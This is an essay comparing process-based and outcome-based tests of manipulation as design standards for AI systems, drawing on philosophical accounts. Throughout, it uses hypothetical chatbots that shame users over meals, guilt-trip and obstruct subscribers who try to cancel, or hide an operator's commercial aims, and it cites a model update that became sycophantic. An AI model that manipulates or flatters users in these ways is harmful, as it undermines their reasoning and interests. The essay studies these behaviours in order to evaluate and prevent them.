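# Process and outcome tests of manipulation as design standards for AI

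## What are the two tests, and what would a design standard use them for?

Manipulation is a kind of influence that people usually consider morally suspect and distinguish from both honest argument and force. Philosophers have argued since at least the 1970s about where it begins, mostly with human manipulators in mind, such as lovers, advertisers, politicians and doctors. Companies that build conversational AI now face the same question, because a system that gives advice, sells things or keeps people company influences its users in nearly every exchange. That influence is often useful, so the developer needs a rule for which kinds to exclude.

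The candidate rules fall into two families. A process test is based on how an influence works on the person's reasoning, regardless of the result, while an outcome test is based on the result alone. A fraudster who lies to a pensioner to get his savings fails both. The tests conflict when a bad method does someone good or an honest argument ends badly, and a system with millions of users will produce cases of each.

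### Forms of influence

Influence here means anything one party does that changes what another believes, wants, feels or does. Much of it is innocent, as when a passenger yells to warn the driver of an accident (Klenk 2024, *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*). Some influence is unintentional, as when a very tall person intimidates people just by being tall.

Rational persuasion is influence by offering relevant facts, sound reasons or trustworthy evidence. This definition is based on El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), who add in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* that the audience must be able to follow the argument. On their view, a sound argument in jargon that the listener cannot understand is closer to manipulation in disguise.

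*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) defines coercion as restricting a person's acceptable alternatives, for example by threatening violence. Deception means deliberately causing false beliefs. A nudge is a subtle, non-coercive influence that someone builds into a choice to get people to choose better, such as putting healthier dishes at eye level in a cafeteria.

Manipulation has no agreed definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into those that see manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and notes that a minority of philosophers doubt any definition will work. Its examples of everyday manipulation include guilt trips, nagging, making someone doubt her own judgment, and sulking until a friend gives in, which do not obviously have much in common. Anyone who defines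 manipulation as whatever lies between rational persuasion and coercion, and also holds that it is always wrong, has condemned every influence except argument, a conclusion few people would accept.

### The tests as stated

Under the process test, an influence is manipulation if it bypasses or subverts the person's reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by a Google DeepMind team (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), uses a definition of this type, in which the manipulator deliberately circumvents or degrades the target's capacity to reason. The attempt doesn't have to succeed or cause harm to count as manipulation.

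The outcome test comes in two versions. On the harm version, an influence is manipulation if it leaves the person's interests worse off than they would have been under some baseline. On the endorsement version, it is manipulation if it changes the person in a way that he or she would not approve of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a related idea when it describes rational persuasion as honest argument that leads people to "authentically endorse" their new beliefs. The versions differ largely in who has the authority to judge. An outside observer can judge harm even if the person protests, whereas endorsement is up to the person, although someone usually has to guess what he or she would say with full information and time to think.

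*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, holds that whether influence is manipulative depends on whose interests it serves. This sounds like an outcome test, but it judges the purpose of the influence rather than its result. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* gives an example. An AI agent that prompts a person to stand up because her vital signs suggest a health risk seems to be supporting her, but an agent that issues the identical prompt mainly to satisfy an insurer's compliance requirement may be engaging in exploitative manipulation. She stands up in both cases, and her health may improve equally. Applying this criterion therefore requires evidence about the operator's objectives, which neither the wording of the prompt nor the user's medical record will supply.

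### One message, different facts

Klenk imagines a digital health assistant that goes through a user's recent purchases and tells them, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." His point is that without criteria, nobody can say whether this is manipulation. The example is also a good trial for the two tests, because an investigator would look in different places to apply each one.

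To apply the process test, one needs to know how the message is supposed to influence the user, regardless of what he eats the next day. This includes whether the message contains or points to a reason, such as a goal the user set last week or the salt content of the dish, and whether shame is a fitting response to ordering a meal. One also needs to know whether the user would change course because he has learned something about his diet or to make an unpleasant feeling stop. On some accounts, it also matters why the system produced this sentence when a more informative one was available.

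The harm version depends almost entirely on what happened to him afterwards. He may have started cooking at home and seen his blood pressure fall, or he may have begun skipping meals. His starting point also matters. El-Sayed and colleagues observe that persuading people to track calories can help one person reach a healthy weight and push another, who is already underweight, further into danger. The investigator also has to choose a baseline, because the message may have helped compared with silence but done worse than a plain remark about salt.

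The endorsement version depends on what the user thinks of the change, ideally once he knows that the assistant had read his purchase history and what the remark was meant to do to him. He might say that he needed the push, or that he eats better now but resents having been humiliated into it. In the second case, a test of the change alone would allow the message even though he objects to the method.

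Suppose the assistant sends the same sentence to two people and shame works on both in the same way. One ends up healthier and the other develops an eating disorder. The two messages get the same result under a process test but different results under the harm version, which could not have been applied on the day the assistant sent them.

### What manipulation is, and what is wrong with it

People arguing about cases like this tend to confuse two questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them the identification question (which influences are manipulative?) and the evaluation question (when is manipulation wrong, and why?). One of its cases shows the difference. An interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb, which clearly seems to be manipulation but also seems justified. Many philosophers would say that manipulation is only *pro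 tanto* wrong, meaning it always counts against an act but weightier considerations can override it. Others think that in some settings, such as a stage drama or a feint in football, it does not count against the act at all.

Harm to the target explains only part of what is wrong with manipulation. If it were the only thing wrong, manipulating people for their own good would not be wrong at all, and hardly anyone believes that. For example, people still argue about paternalistic nudges even after someone shows that the nudges benefit people.

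This argument weakens an outcome test less than it may seem to, because it concerns the evaluation question. A developer could accept all of it and still decide, with limited staff and time, to forbid only manipulation that harms users. The developer would still have to explain which influences are manipulative, because the outcome clause only selects among them. The argument is a stronger objection to using harm to *define* manipulation, since beneficial manipulation would then be impossible by definition.

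Defining manipulation as wrongful influence doesn't help either. The Encyclopedia reports the philosopher Allen Wood's objection that moral argument does better when its terms pick out objective facts, which can then serve as reasons for condemning something. The objection is even stronger for a written standard. A person labeling ten thousand chatbot replies couldn't use a rule against wrongful influence, because she would have to decide whether each reply was wrongful before she could apply the rule.

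El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. *Process harm* is the harm that manipulation itself does to a person's autonomy or the integrity of their thinking. *Outcome harm* is the damage that follows from the influence. In their scheme, manipulation does process harm and may also do outcome harm. Rational persuasion does no process harm but can still do outcome harm, as when an AI system gives someone good reasons to adopt a healthier diet and the person slides into restrictive eating. Because honest argument can also lead to bad outcomes, the researchers identify manipulation by its process and assess the damage separately.

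They also argue for putting process first, partly on the grounds that people widely agree in opposing process harms but dispute which outcomes are harmful. That seems only half right, because people broadly agree that subverting someone's reasoning is bad but disagree about which messages do it. The long dispute over nudges is good evidence of this disagreement.

### What a standard must do that a definition need not

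A design standard is a criterion that people use to specify, train, evaluate or release an AI system. Several developers have published documents that serve as design standards. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists manipulation among the uses of its models that the company will not allow. The constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models is more detailed and contains wording of both types. It describes manipulation as influence through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency", which is a process test. It also lists protections that businesses deploying Claude cannot switch off, and one of these uses outcome wording, ruling out psychologically manipulating users "against their own interests". The process wording settles whether a business may instruct the health assistant to shame its users if the shaming does them good, but the outcome wording leaves this open.

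The same constitution permits appeals to emotion that are "accurate and relevant", so the verdict on the shame message would depend on whether shame is an accurate response to a meal. Sensible people could easily disagree about that. Their disagreement would matter little for a dictionary entry, which only has to help readers understand the word and can leave borderline cases open. A standard has to do at least three more things.

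A design standard has to guide training. In one common method that Klenk describes, people label sample outputs as more or less manipulative, and the developer then adjusts the model to fit their labels. The labellers can read the conversation but can't see what happens to the user over the next six months, so an outcome test gives them little help unless someone uses it to predict which kinds of text lead to which outcomes.

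A design standard has to be checkable before release. As Akbulut and colleagues read the European Union's AI Act, it prohibits subliminal and exploitative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A regulator can apply that rule to a product on the market, using complaints and records. A developer deciding whether to release a model has to rely mainly on the model's behaviour, and cannot ethically harm volunteers to find out whether the model would harm customers. The DeepMind team therefore measured changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour as a proxy for harm. This is a reasonable substitute, although a person's beliefs can change without the person being harmed.

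The test also has to give the same result whether it is applied by the labeller, an outside auditor, a second company, or a language model labelling in a person's place. This is hard to achieve when specialists disagree about what manipulation is. Klenk adds that ordinary people's judgments about manipulation sometimes differ strikingly from the accounts philosophers defend, and that users have a questionable record of spotting it.

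A clear written prohibition is not enough for these purposes. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models conform to their developers' specifications, notes that an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model too flattering and agreeable, although OpenAI's specification already discouraged such sycophancy.

### Choosing a definition, and the ways it can go wrong

Klenk distinguishes two criteria for choosing a definition of manipulation. Under the narrow criterion, a definition is appropriate if it captures all cases of manipulation and only those. Under the broad criterion, it also matters what happens when people use the definition, including whether they can apply it and whether it has morally bad side effects.

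The choice affects what engineers build. A team that thinks of manipulation as hidden influence might fix the health assistant by adding a notice that the message draws on the user's purchase history. A team that thinks of it as pressure would see no improvement, because the notice doesn't make the user feel any less ashamed.

A definition can fail the narrow criterion by wrongly forbidding acceptable influence (a false positive) or wrongly permitting manipulation (a false negative). Both tests can produce either error. If the process test is read so strictly that any influence other than argument counts as bypassing reason, it wrongly forbids the passenger's yell, which alarms the driver without offering an argument. If manipulation must also be hidden to count, the test wrongly permits the shame message, which the user can plainly see. The harm version wrongly forbids the honest dietary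 advice that ended in an eating disorder, and wrongly permits shaming any user who happens to eat better afterwards.

A developer can often reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Klenk discusses a 2021 paper by Zachary Kenton and colleagues that deliberately chose a wide definition, on the grounds that covering more would make the resulting system safer. Kenton's group conceded that the definition might be too wide, and Klenk worries that designers would then have to meet requirements that have little to do with manipulation. The narrow criterion cannot settle this trade-off because it counts any misclassification as a failure. The broad criterion can help settle it by letting a developer consider how each error would harm the people talking to the system.

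Choosing a test as a design standard also risks favoring convenience over accuracy. A ban on the word "ashamed" would be easy to train on and to check before release, and everyone would apply it the same way, but the assistant could still humiliate people in other words. As Klenk says, it is unresolved how far practical considerations may outweigh accuracy.

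## What does it mean for influence to bypass or undermine reasoning?

Bypassing someone's reasoning is a metaphor, and a person labelling chatbot replies under a process test would need to know what it means. Philosophers who hold the bypass account, which says that manipulation goes around or damages rational deliberation, have given the metaphor at least half a dozen meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents them roughly as a series in which each fixes a problem with the one before, although the philosophers didn't publish them in that order.

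The idea that manipulation bypasses reason seems natural because manipulation contrasts with rational persuasion. But writers who say this often leave it unclear whether they are defining manipulation or describing something it tends to do, and only a definition would help the labeller.

### No deliberation at all

On the most literal version of this view, an influence is manipulation if it produces behaviour without input from the person's deliberation. The usual example is a subliminal advertisement that gets people to buy Coke without their noticing any message. Other examples would be hypnosis and conditioning, which builds a habit through repeated rewards or punishments. If these techniques worked as people imagine, they would clearly be manipulation, but the Encyclopedia says that popular accounts almost certainly exaggerate their power wildly.

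The philosopher Eric Cave distinguishes a person's "concerns", which are conscious, from motives the person doesn't know about. He defines *motive manipulation* as influence that works on the unconscious motives. For example, a dealer might sell a man a sports car by playing on a fear of ageing that the man doesn't know he has. Cave does not claim that all manipulation works this way.

The view that manipulation must bypass deliberation entirely misses almost everything that people ordinarily call manipulation. Nagging, guilt trips and other everyday examples leave the target deliberating. For example, a woman whose friend threatens to sulk thinks about the sulking and decides that giving in is easier.

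A chatbot's users consciously read its replies, so a developer would find few candidates for influence that bypasses reasoning. One might be an app that gives praise on an unpredictable schedule until people open it from habit. The developer would need experimental evidence, for example that use follows the schedule even among people who say they no longer want the app. Cave's version would also require knowing which motives a user is unaware of, which is rarely clear from a chat log. A chatbot could repeatedly nag and frighten people and still comply with a standard of this kind.

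### Hidden influence

A weaker version says that manipulation bypasses *conscious* reasoning by escaping the person's notice. The political theorist Alan Ware suggested in 1981 that the target of manipulation does not know or understand how the influence works on her. Alan Strudler later described a narrower kind of manipulation, which succeeds only because the person is unaware of the chain of events behind it.

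The best-known version today is by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who hold that manipulation is influence that the target is not conscious of and could not easily become conscious of. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they apply this to information technology, defining online manipulation as covert influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions.

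This version handles framing effects well. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% of patients survive it than when they hear that 10% die. A patient who agrees after hearing the survival figure has deliberated, but probably didn't notice that the wording influenced him. This version also explains why manipulation seems to threaten autonomy, since people can't critically examine an influence they don't know about.

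There is also a theoretical reason to define manipulation as hidden, which Klenk calls the demarcation dilemma in *(Online) Manipulation*. Suppose the target sees exactly what the manipulator is doing. If she goes along willingly, it is hard to say what was wrong with the influence, and if she goes along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. Either way, manipulation no longer seems to be a separate category. Requiring it to be hidden avoids the problem, because persuasion and coercion both happen in the open.

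Klenk nonetheless rejects the requirement, because some manipulation is obvious to its target. He borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which a father tells his daughter all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She feels very guilty and cancels the trip. In another case, from Moti Gorin, an employee who wants a promotion drinks in front of a rival who is a recovering alcoholic, and praises drunkenness to her until she relapses. A software equivalent is the "roach motel", a design that makes cancelling a service so tiring that people give up. Klenk points out that these users often know what the company is doing.

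Defenders can reply that these are not cases of manipulation. If the daughter could not resist, her father coerced her, and if she could, he persuaded her with a bad reason. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, allow room for such a reply. It is consistent, but it gives developers little help because they would still need a second rule to cover guilt trips and cancellation obstacles. It also stretches the word "coercion", since nobody threatened the daughter with anything worse than her parents' distress.

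The hidden-influence version also counts too much influence as manipulation. Klenk notes that psychologists have found that many ordinary decisions come from processes outside conscious deliberation, and influencing those processes often seems legitimate. He also asks whether what must be hidden is the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism, or the way someone produced the influence. If it is the last, any text, even a correct bus timetable, would count as manipulative if it came from a chatbot that doesn't identify itself as AI.

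Once the developer has chosen among these, hiddenness is relatively easy to check. She could ask users after a conversation what the chatbot was trying to get them to do and how, and compare their answers with the operator's instructions. To find out whether they could *easily* have become aware of the influence, she could give another group the same transcripts and ten minutes to look for it. The chatbot would do well on this test if most people spotted what it was trying to do, whether or not they resisted it.

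### What a disclosure label changes

Suppose the operator of a companion chatbot doesn't want to lose subscribers. When a user tries to cancel, the chatbot tells her how lonely it will be, asks her to explain herself and sends her through six menus. The operator then adds a prominent label: "I am an AI, and I will try to keep you subscribed, partly by appealing to your feelings." Once she has read and understood it, the intended outcome, the mechanism and the AI origin are no longer hidden, so under the hidden-influence version the chatbot is no longer manipulating her. But the replies and the six menus haven't changed, and she may still feel guilty, or get tired and give up on cancelling.

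Klenk traces this problem to what he calls the covertness counterfactual, the claim that an influence would not have been manipulation if the target had uncovered it. This claim follows from defining manipulation as hidden. Suppose a car salesman tries to sell a more expensive model by appealing to a buyer's pride, and the buyer realizes what he is doing. On this view, no manipulation took place. Klenk objects that whether an act is manipulative should depend on what the manipulator does, not on whether the target notices, which may be a matter of luck.

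He also has a moral objection. If noticing the influence would have prevented the manipulation, a victim who could have noticed seems partly at fault. Policymakers may draw the same conclusion and teach the public to spot tricks, which is usually easier politically, instead of restraining the companies that use them. A label shifts even more of the blame to the victim, because the operator can say it warned everyone.

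Klenk imagines Zaire, an expert in online behavioural targeting who has no plans to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows how the targeting works and that someone is making money from it, and she does her best to ignore it, but she begins to doubt her decision. She would learn nothing new from a label on the advertisements. An imagined case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that someone can understand an influence without being free of it.

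Labels can work, and Strudler's condition helps explain when. If an influence succeeds only because a person is unaware of something, telling her about it removes the influence. A user who learns that a brand pays the chatbot to recommend its shoes can discount the recommendation. Guilt and fatigue don't depend on ignorance in this way. The developer could test a label by randomly choosing which users see it. If users abandon their cancellations just as often with the label as without it, the label has changed the verdict on the chatbot without reducing its influence.

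A defender of the hidden-influence view could argue that the label doesn't guarantee awareness. Jongepier and Klenk suggest that people may know "in some 'cognitive' sense" that a platform is manipulating them, yet in another sense not know it while they are absorbed in using it. A user who read a label when she signed up in March may not be thinking of it during an emotional conversation in June. A test that accounted for this would have to measure what users are aware of during the conversation, which is much harder than asking them afterwards. It still wouldn't address the six menus, since the user is aware of every one of them.

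Another repair is to define manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence. This fixes the case of the car salesman, who was manipulative whether or not the buyer caught him. Klenk notes that some defenders of the hidden-influence account, including Susser and his co-authors, explicitly reject this change because they think manipulation has to succeed in staying hidden. The change would make no difference for the companion chatbot, because an operator that displays a prominent label is not attempting to hide anything.

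### Hidden intent

Perhaps manipulative influence can be visible as long as its purpose is hidden. The philosopher Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. Gregory Whitfield defines manipulation partly by methods that hide the manipulator's intentions and make them deniable.

Shakespeare's Iago fits this version well. Othello knows that Iago is talking to him about his wife, but he mistakes Iago, who means to destroy him, for a friend. This version also explains why exaggerated advice works best on people who think the adviser is neutral. They know that someone is influencing them but see little reason to resist.

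Nagging is again the counterexample. A teenager who asks for a new phone every evening for a month is not hiding what he wants, and neither are friends who press someone to smoke. Whitfield answers that the manipulator only needs to be able to plausibly deny his intentions, but as the Encyclopedia observes, nagging and peer pressure don't obviously require even that.

Applying this version to a chatbot would mean comparing the purpose it presents to users with the purpose it serves. An assistant might describe itself as an impartial financial adviser when its operator has instructed it to favour a partner bank's products. The developer can read those instructions and knows what behaviour the training rewarded. An outside auditor who can see only the chat window would have to infer the purpose from patterns across many conversations. This comparison concerns the operator's intentions, and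 whether the system could have intentions of its own is a separate problem.

The disclosure loophole also applies here. The companion chatbot's operator states on the label that the chatbot is meant to keep subscribers, so the operator has no hidden intent.

### Non-rational influences on deliberation

Joseph Raz does not require manipulation to be hidden. He says coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". Philosophers can develop this into the view that manipulation introduces non-rational influences into deliberation. The person may deliberate at length and see exactly what is happening, but something other than a reason affects the outcome.

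This version can identify open manipulation. Klenk gives the example of someone who prompts a generative AI system to guilt-trip a person into donating to charity. This counts as manipulation even if the donor recognises the guilt trip, because guilt still influences the decision where reasons should.

The bypass account also seems to condemn a good deal of innocent influence, such as dressing up for a job interview. One response is to broaden the conception of reason so that an appeal to emotion can count as rational. But the Encyclopedia points out that we would then have to say which emotional appeals are manipulative, which is close to the question the bypass account was supposed to answer.

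A developer could test whether a non-rational element of a message is responsible for its effect. Take the health assistant that shames a user over a meal. She could have it send one group of volunteers a remark about the salt content of their dinner order, a second group the shaming remark alone, and a third group both. If shame alone changes as many orders as the two together, the information about salt probably contributed little. She would still have to judge, separately from the experiment, whether using shame is acceptable before she could call the result manipulation.

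Reading the messages is not enough to identify manipulation either. Klenk doubts that a message's words are inherently linked to whether it is manipulative. His example is the sentence "you promised to give it to me!", which might be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation. He concludes that bypassing rationality is harder to turn into a usable criterion than hidden influence. This helps explain why hidden influence remains popular as a criterion despite its counterexamples.

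### Reasoning used but damaged

Other accounts say that manipulation engages a person's reasoning and makes it go wrong. The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby distinguishes reason-bypassing influence, which works without engaging a person's reasoning, from reason-countering influence, which works against it. A pre-ticked box that renews a subscription could bypass reasoning, since the user may never think about renewal. If a chatbot frightens her while she is deciding whether to cancel, she does think about it, but she has to reason against her fear. A developer would check whether users considered the choice in the first case, and how well they considered it in the second.

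Jason Hanna suggests that manipulation, or at least some of it, is the intentional use of non-rational means that worsen the target's deliberation. Focusing someone's attention on one frightening possibility until she can't weigh anything else is a clear case. Unlike the previous version, his account can allow a graphic warning about smoking, as long as it leaves people thinking about the risk at least as well as before.

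To measure this in a chatbot, a developer would have to compare people who discussed a decision with it to people who made the same decision without it. She might check whether people in each group can name the main considerations on both sides, and whether they change their minds when she adds a fact that ought to be decisive. She would need a standard of good deliberation to score the results, because a user who names fewer considerations may have become confused or may have learned that several of them don't matter.

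Hanna's account also seems to miss people who manipulate with good arguments. Jongepier and Klenk discuss a case of Gorin's in which a politician finds that voters care about the environment and gives them sound arguments for protecting it. He doesn't care about the environment and only wants to win. Nothing goes wrong in the voters' reasoning. Gorin still considers this manipulation, and defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, whether or not it bypasses or subverts anyone's rationality.

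The politician case is less decisive than it looks. Voters who learned the truth would certainly feel manipulated, but possibly because they had thought he was sincere, and the hidden-intent version can explain that. If he had announced that he was saying whatever would get him elected, and his arguments were still sound, it is much less clear that he would be manipulating anyone. Gorin's definition may also count harmless influence as manipulation. A host who tells a nervous guest a joke purely because it will relax him isn't tracking reasons, but hardly anyone would object.

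Even so, Gorin's idea suggests a test that developers can run without users. They can change the facts so that the reason for a message disappears and see whether the message changes. If the health assistant shames people over a salty takeaway and also over a bowl of lentils, or urges every user to stay subscribed whether or not the service is useful to them, its influence is not tracking reasons. Passing would be weaker evidence, because the assistant might shame people only over unhealthy meals and still use shame where a fact would do. The test also doesn't show whether a failure to track reasons is deliberate, which Gorin's definition requires.

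Massimo Renzo's 2025 account is the most developed of these. For Renzo, a manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond adequately to her reasons, in order to make her fall short. She can fall short by failing to do what she has reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason. The manipulator exploits her rational agency rather than bypassing it, because he depends on her trying to work out what to do.

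The clause about wrong reasons lets Renzo's account cover manipulation that benefits its target. The Encyclopedia describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a man who manipulates her into keeping to her decision. She has excellent reason to stay away, but if she does so because the man made her feel guilty and not because her partner is dangerous, Renzo can still say that the man manipulated her. Likewise, the health assistant may have manipulated a user whose blood pressure fell, if he changed his diet only to stop feeling ashamed.

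A developer applying this account would have to know why users acted. She could ask them, though people are not always good judges of their own motives. She could also check whether the change lasts after the feeling has gone. If the user still orders the lentils a month after the assistant stopped commenting, and can explain what salt does to his blood pressure, he is probably responding to a reason now, even if he started out of shame. But she would have to wait as long for that evidence as for the evidence an outcome test requires.

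Nagging is a hard case for Renzo's account too. The parents who finally buy the phone may do so to get a quiet evening. That is a good reason to spend money, but the nagging created it. Whether the parents have fallen short depends on which of their reasons Renzo means.

### Which reasons count

The Encyclopedia presents this question as the main challenge for accounts on which manipulation damages our response to reasons. Reasons can be objective or subjective, and moral or prudential (concerned with one's own good), among other distinctions. Jongepier and Klenk report a related distinction from Gorin's work. An influence can stop someone's rational capacities from working properly "narrowly", given the person's information, beliefs and preferences, or "broadly", given the reasons that objectively exist.

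The two readings can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a man asks a shop's chatbot whether to reorder a herbal supplement. He wrongly believes that his doctor approved it, and it interferes with his heart medicine. The chatbot, which has access to his medical notes, reminds him how much he trusts his doctor, and he reorders. His decision is sensible given what he believes, so on the narrow reading nothing has gone wrong with his reasoning, but on the broad reading he has fallen far short of reasoning well, and the chatbot contributed to that.

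Now suppose that a different chatbot frightens the man out of taking the supplement with a story about an unrelated product. On the narrow reading, the story interfered with his reasoning, because he gave up a choice that his own evidence supported. On the broad reading, he reached the conclusion that the facts support, although Renzo would add that he reached it for the wrong reason. A developer could apply the narrow reading by looking in the conversation for signs of what the man believed, but she would need a pharmacist to assess the supplement before she could apply the broad one.

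Moral and prudential reasons can diverge in the same way. If a chatbot guilt-trips someone with few savings into giving to famine relief, it may bring her closer to what she has moral reason to do but further from what is good for her. An account stated only in terms of "reasons" leaves open which kind matters.

The choice of which reasons count affects how far a process test can stay independent of an outcome test. If the reasons that count are objective facts about what is good for the person, an auditor has to decide what the person's interests are before deciding whether the chatbot undermined their reasoning. The harm version of the outcome test requires the same judgment. The process test would still have an advantage, because the auditor would not have to wait and see what happened to the person, but it could no longer avoid disputes about what is good for people.

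Counting only what a person herself considers a reason avoids those disputes. But it allows a chatbot to exploit any false belief the user already holds, as the one selling the supplement did, as long as the chatbot doesn't introduce a new one.

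## Do trickery and pressure mark manipulation better?

A labeller who can't tell which reasons count might do better looking for something more concrete, such as a false belief, an excessive fear or a penalty for saying no. On the trickery account, manipulation induces faulty beliefs, desires, emotions or attention. On the pressure account, it penalises refusal, but not severely enough to count as coercion. Both are process tests because neither depends on how things turn out for the person.

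### Faulty mental states

Deception gives someone a false belief. In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle extended this idea to desires and emotions. He compared beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that each have an ideal setting, and in his view a manipulator tries to move a lever away from that setting. Ideally, a belief is true and relevant to the choice at hand, a desire matches what the person thinks she has reason to do, and an emotion fits the situation and draws attention to what matters most in it.

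On this view, the direction of an influence matters more than whether it uses argument. Noggle imagines someone describing starving children vividly so that a listener feels sad enough to give their suffering its proper weight. He calls this "non-rational counseling" and does not consider it manipulation, because it moves the listener towards the ideal. He can therefore say which emotional appeals are acceptable, a question the bypass account left open.

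Barnhill tests the idea on pairs of similar cases in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*. The father whose daughter cancelled her trip out of guilt manipulated her if he knew that the guilt was excessive. A father who makes his daughter feel guilty about embezzling money doesn't manipulate her, because she ought to feel guilty. A homeowner who bakes cookies before a viewing manipulates the buyers, because a pleasant smell is a poor reason to buy a house. A bakery that attracts customers with the same smell doesn't, because the smell is a good reason to buy a cookie. Checking only for appeals to guilt or the smell of baking would therefore misclassify one case in each pair.

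Claudia Mills proposed a narrower version in 1995, in which a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. This is probably the easiest version to apply to a chatbot, because the reasons are in the text. If the chatbot tells a customer that only two rooms are left, the developer can check the bookings. But Barnhill points out that the homeowner with the cookies never offers the buyers a reason. A chatbot could similarly influence people by its tone, or by mentioning the expensive option first.

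### Barnhill's self-interest clause

Barnhill accepts most of Noggle's account but thinks it covers too much. She excludes lying and intimidation, and admits these exclusions look ad hoc. She also requires the influence to be direct, so secretly drugging someone doesn't count. Her most important change is to require that the person fall short of the ideals "in ways typically not in her self-interest", or in ways likely to be against the person's interest in the present context.

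Barnhill added this clause because of cases like that of an adviser who tells a president that invading a country will help him win re-election. The president invades out of excessive self-interest, so he falls short of an ideal, and the adviser knows it. She still thinks the adviser has only given him information and advice.

Barnhill does not require manipulation to make people act against their own interests, because a nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine manipulates him for his own good. Barnhill therefore considers whether a type of response usually serves people's interests. Responding to flirtation usually does not, even though it did here. The words about the present context cover responses that are usually useful but harmful in a particular case. For example, an adviser who secretly works for the president's opponent might stoke the president's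 competitive streak because it will lose him votes.

This adds an outcome condition to a process definition, but the condition is weaker than it may appear. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes Barnhill as requiring that manipulation hurt the target's self-interest, but the example of the nurse's patient shows that she doesn't require this in every case. The difference is useful to a developer, who could apply Barnhill's clause before release by studying, for example, how people usually fare when they decide in a panic. The developer wouldn't have to wait to see what happens to each user, but would still need a view about what is good for people.

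The clause also ignores losses to other people. Suppose a chatbot helps a man divide an inheritance with his sister and stokes his greed until he takes more than his share. He has fallen short of an ideal, but in a way that typically serves his interests, so on Barnhill's definition the chatbot hasn't manipulated him. That may be right about manipulation, but a standard based on this definition would need another rule to protect the sister.

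### Whose standard makes a mental state faulty?

Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, explains why Noggle judges manipulation by the influencer's own belief about what is ideal for the target. Noggle doubted that an objective standard for emotions exists, because reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for shame or mere regret. He rejected the target's standard because an influencer who didn't know it could never tell whether she was manipulating. On his view manipulation resembles lying, because a liar says what he believes to be false, whether or not it is.

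This means sincere people can't manipulate. Noggle accepts this even for a racist who stirs up racial fears that he considers appropriate. Werner presses the point with a racist school principal who uses a condescending tone to frighten a student and keep her from thinking clearly, because he believes she ought to defer to people like him. Werner also imagines Egon, who is convinced that everyone else's ideal state is whatever serves Egon. By the influencer's standard, Egon can lie and play on people's emotions all his life without manipulating anyone.

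Werner finds this result counter-intuitive, and it does seem too much to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists philosophers, including Jason Hanna, who use an objective standard instead. On their view, the principal manipulates the student because her fear is unwarranted, whatever he believes.

Under the influencer's standard, an auditor would have to investigate what the company believed. Suppose a chatbot warns people that they will lose their photos if they cancel, but the photos are safe. The warning was manipulative if internal memos show that the product team knew this, but not if the team believed the warning. A company could therefore avoid a finding of manipulation by never checking whether its warnings are true.

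An objective standard closes that loophole but gives the developer more work. She could easily find out what happens to the photos, but she would also have to determine how worried a person should be about losing them, which is harder. Werner notes that Noggle doesn't discuss making some norms objective and leaving others to the influencer. A developer could do roughly that by holding the chatbot to the facts on factual matters and publishing in advance which emotions the company considers fitting in which situations. An auditor could check replies against the list, and outsiders could object if its standards resembled Egon's.

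### Costs for saying no

A chatbot that asks a user five times whether she really wants to cancel may tire her out without giving her any false belief or unfitting emotion. The Encyclopedia lists nagging, peer pressure, emotional blackmail and charm offensives as tactics that don't seem to involve trickery. Klenk adds the case of a husband who threatens to hurt himself if his wife doesn't eat the food he cooked. If he means it, her alarm is appropriate.

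The pressure account handles these cases better. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early version in their 1986 book on informed consent. In their example, a physician makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that taking it is best, but he agrees because he is intimidated and wants to stay on good terms with the doctor. Refusing would have been awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult. Faden and her co-authors regard such cases, which lie between persuasion and coercion, as manipulation.

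Joel Feinberg similarly places manipulation on a spectrum of force that runs from outright compulsion to simple requests. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver argue that manipulation begins when the influencer stops trying mainly to convince the person in good faith and instead tries to get agreement by pressing on whatever will move him. On their account, it becomes coercion when the incentives are so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist.

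Developers can measure many forms of pressure. They can count the screens between a user and the cancel button, or the times a chatbot repeats a request after a refusal. The companion chatbot with six menus would fail the pressure test even with a disclosure label.

Pressure is a difficult test for manipulation because honest influence often uses it too. A library fines people for returning books late, and an app may repeat a reminder about insulin until the patient responds. Klenk complains that nobody has yet given an adequate analysis of pressure. Without one, an auditor can report that refusing took eleven minutes but can't tell from the pressure account alone whether that is too long.

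Most of the philosophers who describe manipulative pressure don't claim that all manipulation works this way. The two accounts give different results for a chatbot that tries to keep people subscribed:

| Tactic | Trickery account | Pressure account |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerating the benefits of staying | Covers it | Misses it |
| Making the user doubt her own judgment | Covers it | Misses it |
| Inducing excessive guilt about leaving | Covers it | Covers it if guilt is a cost |
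| Asking again after every refusal | Misses it | Covers it |
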